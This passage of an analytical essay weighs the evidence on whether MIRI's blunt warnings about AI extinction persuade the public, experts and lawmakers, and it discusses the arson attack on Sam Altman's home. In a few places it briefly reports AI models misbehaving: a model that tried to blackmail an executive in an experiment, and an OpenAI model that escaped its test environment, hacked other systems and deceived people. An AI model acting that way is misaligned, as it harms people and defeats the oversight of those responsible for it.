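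In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a milder warning on people who had not signed up for a talk about the dangers of AI. They paid 97 Americans without a computing background to read a packet they called "Doomsday". It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of an experiment in which its model tried to blackmail an executive. The packet mentions a possible "risk to humanity" but never uses the word "extinction", and it often uses "may" and "could".

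Afterward, these readers saw AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to MIRI's argument. The shift in views of AI's effect on society is the easiest to trust, because people answered the same question both times. The questions on testing and loss of control changed between surveys, which could explain some of the difference in answers. This part of the study also only compared answers before and after, with no separate control group in the analysis.

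In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Wilson reported a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterward, 52 percent were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56 percent were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. A short explanation of the danger can apparently win some people over too, at least briefly.

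Such immediate reactions are weak evidence that people will act on a message, as research on climate change suggests. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which American parents received emotionally intense letters about the climate, which an AI system had written as if from the future. Emotional engagement increased, but the researchers found "clear limits" to what the letters could achieve, and they suggest that making a distant threat feel close may take more than vivid writing. These results apply only loosely to warnings about AI, because most parents already know about climate change, while many people have never heard the argument about superintelligence. A letter that a machine wrote from an imaginary future may also seem fake in a way that a person's sincere warning does not.

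### What makes the danger believable?

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate a message as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script, in July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe seem plausible. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

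For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a real event, the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI model had escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' point about dangers people can picture, and suggests that disbelief was a bigger obstacle than fear.

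The firm doesn't report scores or the number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. For example, it added an admission to the August version that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have helped by itself. The script started with current problems such as jobs and harm to children in both rounds, so the tests can't show how people would have reacted if it had started with extinction.

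In July, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. People evidently don't need to expect extinction to want these policies. But none of the six is nearly as drastic as a worldwide halt, so Duleba could still be right that only the full message would motivate the drastic measures she wants.

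### Expert audiences

Technical readers seem harder to persuade. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety for how much they liked them, agreed with them and learned from them. The favorite was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, himself a machine-learning researcher. Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, just below an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. A commenter pointed out that these two were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. In written answers, some researchers said they disliked the focus on existential risk, the emphasis on fear and the philosophical style. They wanted empirical evidence and to hear from people who work on AI.

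It's hard to know which of these complaints mattered most. The two unpopular pieces were more direct about the danger, but they also differed from the favorites in author, style and technical content. Everyone knew who wrote each piece and went through them in the same suggested order. Gates and Burns also didn't measure whether any piece changed readers' beliefs about the risk, and people can dislike an argument that shifts their view. Gates's own talk ranked second, which is another reason to treat this small pilot with some care.

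The ten self-described experts at Harvard, a more recent group, also didn't move toward Soares. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as whether AI systems that learn from human writing are easier to align. Or they may have heard Soares's case before and already made up their minds. In either case, a politer speaker would probably have made little difference. Failing to persuade experts matters less to MIRI than it would to some organizations, since Duleba doesn't expect to persuade most AI experts.

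### Has anyone tested blunt wording against hedged wording?

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports research with 8,255 people, most of whom took part in survey experiments in 2022 and 2023. The messages dealt with bias in AI, the power of corporations and the people who build these systems. The design was well suited to detecting harmful effects, because some people read no message before answering. But none of the messages covered extinction, so the results can't settle whether warning of it helps or hurts.

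The other studies also do not address most of the dispute. Critics of MIRI may object to its talk of extinction, its stated confidence, its manner or its demand for a halt, and few researchers have tested the effect of changing only one of these.

| Study | What differed between messages | Which of the four it varied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The kind of harm | Naming extinction, but only against other harms |
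| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, since everyone attended the same event | None |
| Hou and colleagues, "Doomsday" packet | Nothing, since everyone in the group read the same text | None |
| Wilson | Nothing among the readers of a single article | None |
| *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* | The approach to climate change | None, since it concerned another danger |
| Engagious | Mainly the evidence for catastrophe | None by itself |
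| Gates and Burns | Author, style and content together | Naming extinction and perhaps manner, mixed with everything else |
| FrameWorks Institute | Explanations of bias, power and human involvement | None |

Political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to Neuroscience News, some people saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination. This again compares one danger with another. None of these studies gave some people a blunt claim about extinction and others a hedged version of the same claim.

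The main experiment by Hou and colleagues is closer in form. They randomly gave 718 people one of four packets about AI, two on language models and two on recommendation systems. For each technology, one packet described the system in human terms, for example by saying nobody understands how models "think", and the other made the same points without such language. When the results for both technologies were combined, the wording made little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, and the remaining result was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style.

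That is mildly encouraging for MIRI, but the two kinds of style are very different. Changing "could kill everyone" to "will kill everyone" requires the reader to believe more, whereas replacing "think" with a drier word barely changes the claim about AI.

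## What has happened since the warnings went public?

Supporters of blunt warnings also cite endorsements and politicians who have joined campaigns about extinction, while critics cite people the warnings repelled and, since April 2026, a violent attack.

### Who endorsed the book?

Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out, Soares described in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* how people had answered requests to endorse it. He recalled approaching only seven national security professionals, the kind of people Duleba had especially wanted to reach. Five praised the book strongly, Shanahan gave his qualified statement, and the seventh had no time. Most people with a slight personal connection to the authors, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also endorsed it. But most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials,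 though some praised the book in private.

Soares called this "pretty solid evidence" that people will listen to someone who speaks bluntly about AI. The national security result is the strongest evidence, because he reports both how many people he approached and how many agreed. Still, seven is a small number, and he doesn't explain how he chose them. He has no such count for the personal connections, because the table of requests "quickly devolved into chaos".

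Endorsing the book also commits a person to much less than it calls for, as Shanahan's doubts about extinction show. Elected officials would have to enact a halt, and when Soares wrote, none of the members of Congress who had praised the book privately would praise it publicly. They may have agreed with it but feared the reaction, or they may just have been polite. A LessWrong commenter argued in early 2026 that many important people seemed to have read the book and that things would look very different if it had persuaded them. That is a fair worry, although a few months is not long for a book to lead to a treaty.

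### Two readings of a veto

Soares advised the drafters of California's SB 1047 to say much more explicitly that AI threatens extinction, and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. They wrote a milder bill, the legislature weakened it, and the governor vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, took this as proof that his advice was wrong, reasoning that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have passed.

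Soares drew the opposite lesson, that the bill's supporters had failed to get their real concern across. As evidence, he quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would entrench existing technology companies. Neither man was treating AI as a threat to everyone's life.

He concedes that he and his friend had each interpreted the veto to fit what they already believed, so it couldn't settle their disagreement. The quotations are also weak evidence because neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on a California bill, and either could have said the same thing after hearing the extinction argument and rejecting it. Vance later read *AI 2027*, a scenario about very rapid AI progress, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, because China might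 not pause as well. Soares found this encouraging because Vance was discussing the real problem, while some of his friends found it alarming. Vance's answer suggests that a politician can hear about the danger and still put the race with China first.

The drafter later moved a little toward Soares's view, saying that endorsements of the book, as they arrived, were "slightly breaking" their idea of what people in Washington would accept. But the drafter was still unsure whether SB 1047 should have been bolder, because an approach that worked in 2025 might have failed in 2023.

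### What did British lawmakers sign?

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that briefs politicians about the risk of extinction from AI, provides better evidence that they can cope with the subject. Gabriel Alfour, who came up with its plan, reports the early results in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026). In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 UK lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Experts had warned that politicians could not cope with hearing about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation. Alfour found that most had never heard of these things, and that once they had, getting them to care was the easiest step.

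The number of lawmakers supporting ControlAI's campaign reached 125 by May 5, 2026, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. About three staff members did the parliamentary work, starting with no contacts. Of the lawmakers they met who did not already support the campaign, just under half signed afterward. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year, about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign, and slightly more than the People's Pledge, which signed up 87 members of Parliament (MPs) in 2011 for a referendum on the European Union.

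The result looks impressive next to the other two campaigns, which dealt with much more familiar subjects. But the campaigns differed in subject, staff and requests as well as candor, so comparing them can't show whether three diligent advisers with a milder message would have collected more or fewer signatures.

The statement that lawmakers signed is fairly mild. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. It says superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to deliver the binding regulation it has promised. It gives no probability and does not ask for a halt, so a lawmaker who thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent could sign it.

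ControlAI's own position is much closer to MIRI's. On its page about its American work, ControlAI says it tells members of the US Congress and their staff that the world needs to prohibit the development of superintelligence. It also drafted a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in 2026 as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would create criminal offenses to enforce a ban and oblige the government to seek a global one.

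Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says that ControlAI informs lawmakers "without mincing words" and that its work led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament, where MIRI's Bourgon testified. So the statement lawmakers sign is milder than the message they hear first. Their signatures show that talk of extinction doesn't stop many politicians from supporting regulation, but they don't show that the signers expect everyone to die or would vote for a halt.

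A commenter on Alfour's post doubted that the signatures meant much. Only 35 of the 112 signatories sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The commenter looked up five of those MPs at random. One had given a speech about superintelligence, and the others had either said nothing about AI or talked about topics such as deepfakes and the climate effects of data centers. Alfour replied that his main point was that the experts had misjudged what politicians would be willing to hear, and his figures support that.

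Another commenter argued that lawmakers may need only information to sign a vague statement, but would have to accept the underlying view of the world to pass a law that stops companies making a lot of money. Duleba gives a similar reason for insisting on the full message, and ControlAI's signatures don't yet test it. The campaign has gone somewhat beyond signatures, with two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let the government shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

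### Did MIRI help start the AI race?

The readers who told Alexander that MIRI had put them off are one sign of harm. A survey of how people came to work on AI safety would count those MIRI recruited, but it would miss people who disliked what they heard from MIRI and avoided the subject afterwards.

Alexander also made a much larger accusation in the same exchange. He said MIRI had introduced the AI company DeepMind to its funders, drawn Sam Altman and Elon Musk into AI, and built excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. MIRI had also said that superintelligence would destroy the world, but Alexander suspected that this warning made less of an impression on investors than the claims about superintelligence's power.

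Bensinger replied that this "just didn't happen". He called the story a myth that spreads because it is funny and because Altman is good at spreading stories that help him. He doesn't think MIRI sped up AI on balance, and thinks any effect was small. He said the fear of accidentally helping the race had constrained everything he wrote during his 13 years at MIRI. He also recalled that when MIRI privately voiced early doubts about OpenAI, people told it that supporting Altman and Musk was crucial because DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was untrustworthy. Shlegeris, who criticized both men, thought Alexander's accusation was "quite unfair".

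Bensinger's experience is good evidence that MIRI tried to be careful, but careful people can still attract the wrong listeners. He says he joined around 2013, three years after DeepMind was founded, so he didn't see MIRI's dealings with DeepMind's founders from the inside. Alexander, however, doesn't show that these founders would have failed to find money or inspiration elsewhere, and both DeepMind and OpenAI could easily have existed without MIRI's help.

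Even if Alexander is right, the episode is weak evidence about the blunt style MIRI adopted later. Investors can learn from a harsh or a gentle warning that superintelligence is possible, and that is the part that attracts them. Alexander's accusation is a reason to be careful about advertising AI's power, and it applies at least as strongly to companies that do so to sell their products.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

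Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, setting a gate on fire but injuring nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that officials found him carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on May 5, according to the Associated Press (2026), and he also faces federal charges. His lawyers say he was having a mental health crisis (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*).

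The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that a Substack account in the suspect's name had posted about the book. That doesn't show that the book influenced what he allegedly did. He had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years before the attack, well over a year before the book appeared. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages there but had no role in the group and took part in none of its campaigns. According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), he wrote on the server in December that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban.

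Altman at first linked the attack to a critical magazine profile of him. Some industry insiders, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Others blamed the warnings themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* criticizes a White House official for treating talk of extinction as incitement, and quotes a commentator who said that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity had to stop. In the recorded debate *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, the engineer John Alioto argued that Yudkowsky's words in TIME had helped create the moment, and the host, Shapira, disagreed.

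Soares replied that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." Yudkowsky argued against violence at length in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He argued that if an attack removed one executive or researcher, someone else would take over the work, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it had wanted. Closing 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of humanity, because everyone would still die, just slightly later. In his view, only a law that applied everywhere could prevent that, and violence would lose the movement the public sympathy it needs to get one. He also wrote that people can predict the force behind a law and avoid it by obeying, unlike the violence of an individual.

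Yudkowsky's argument answers the claim that anyone who believes in the danger ought to approve of violence, but not Lehane's claim about causes, because a distressed or angry person may act on a frightening belief without following the reasoning. Still, one attack can't establish Lehane's claim. Mowshowitz notes that political violence has become more common on many issues in recent years. The fear could also have come from many sources. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that Altman and other chief executives have themselves spent a decade describing AI in existential terms.

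Mowshowitz thinks people who believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence should say so, because it is a statement of cause and effect. But he wants activists to stop calling people at the labs murderers or evil, even when the activists think the words are accurate. His advice would change the tone of some warnings without weakening the claim about extinction. It would also require few changes to MIRI's book, whose title predicts deaths but doesn't call anyone a murderer.

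### Public opinion and the warnings of late 2026

Many Americans now tell pollsters that they share MIRI's fear. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) includes a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), by the polling group AP-NORC, reported that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

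These figures are compatible with surveys in which people rank extinction low compared with other dangers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI. Someone can be somewhat concerned about human survival and still worry more about losing a job. The 73 percent also includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and they may not want to close the world's largest data centers.

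Public support for AI safety rules has been slow to become policy. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Meanwhile, the US government had been removing barriers for the industry, Britain's AI bill had stalled, and the European Union had delayed parts of its AI law. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks money going to groups for and against AI safety has polarized policymakers. She says this has undermined their response just as AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

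David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. If he is right, MIRI and its allies have had a large influence. But Sacks runs a political action committee on AI, and blaming activists is more convenient for the industry than blaming its products. People also had many other reasons to become more worried.

Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes several of these reasons in July. Anthropic had said that its model Mythos was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI had just revealed its part in the Hugging Face incident. Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, argued for urgent action by citing that incident and the companies' own admission that superintelligence could threaten humanity. Someone who had never heard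 of MIRI could make the same argument. Likewise, the evidence Alfour shows lawmakers most often is the 2023 joint statement, which he finds easier to use than a book because it takes so little of their time.

People inside the companies also began asking for a slower pace. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed him (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). These calls overlap with MIRI's warning, but Amodei opposes a general pause. Executives who have watched models improve and misbehave also have reasons for concern that don't depend on Yudkowsky.

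It's impossible to tell from a rise in public worry how much MIRI contributed. Comparing surveys from before and after the book wouldn't help much, because the accidents, the better models and the insiders' warnings would also have affected the later results. MIRI's influence is also easy to underestimate, because some of it may now reach the public through people in the community it built, who may speak more gently and never mention MIRI.

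The content creator Drew Spartz made a video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment that did badly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", drawing on a detail in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to get 10 million views. The stronger wording may well have attracted viewers, but views don't show that anyone believed the warning, and the title described an experiment rather than human extinction.

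Some people who know MIRI well think its kind of advocacy is valuable, though their judgments don't show how many minds it has changed. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said in April 2026 that many people he respects had recently come to see direct advocacy like MIRI's as badly underfunded. Shlegeris, despite his criticism, said that MIRI uses nearly all its support to warn about misaligned AI and argue for a pause, and that he generally favors this.

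Yudkowsky gives one of the few traceable examples of a warning that may have had an effect. When the backers of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, he told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center in another country. They later added a rule against exporting AI chips to countries without similar regulations. Yudkowsky wrote that he was amazed his words had "plausibly had any effect whatsoever". His warning was as blunt as ever, but these people had sought his advice, and he had pointed to a gap they could fix.
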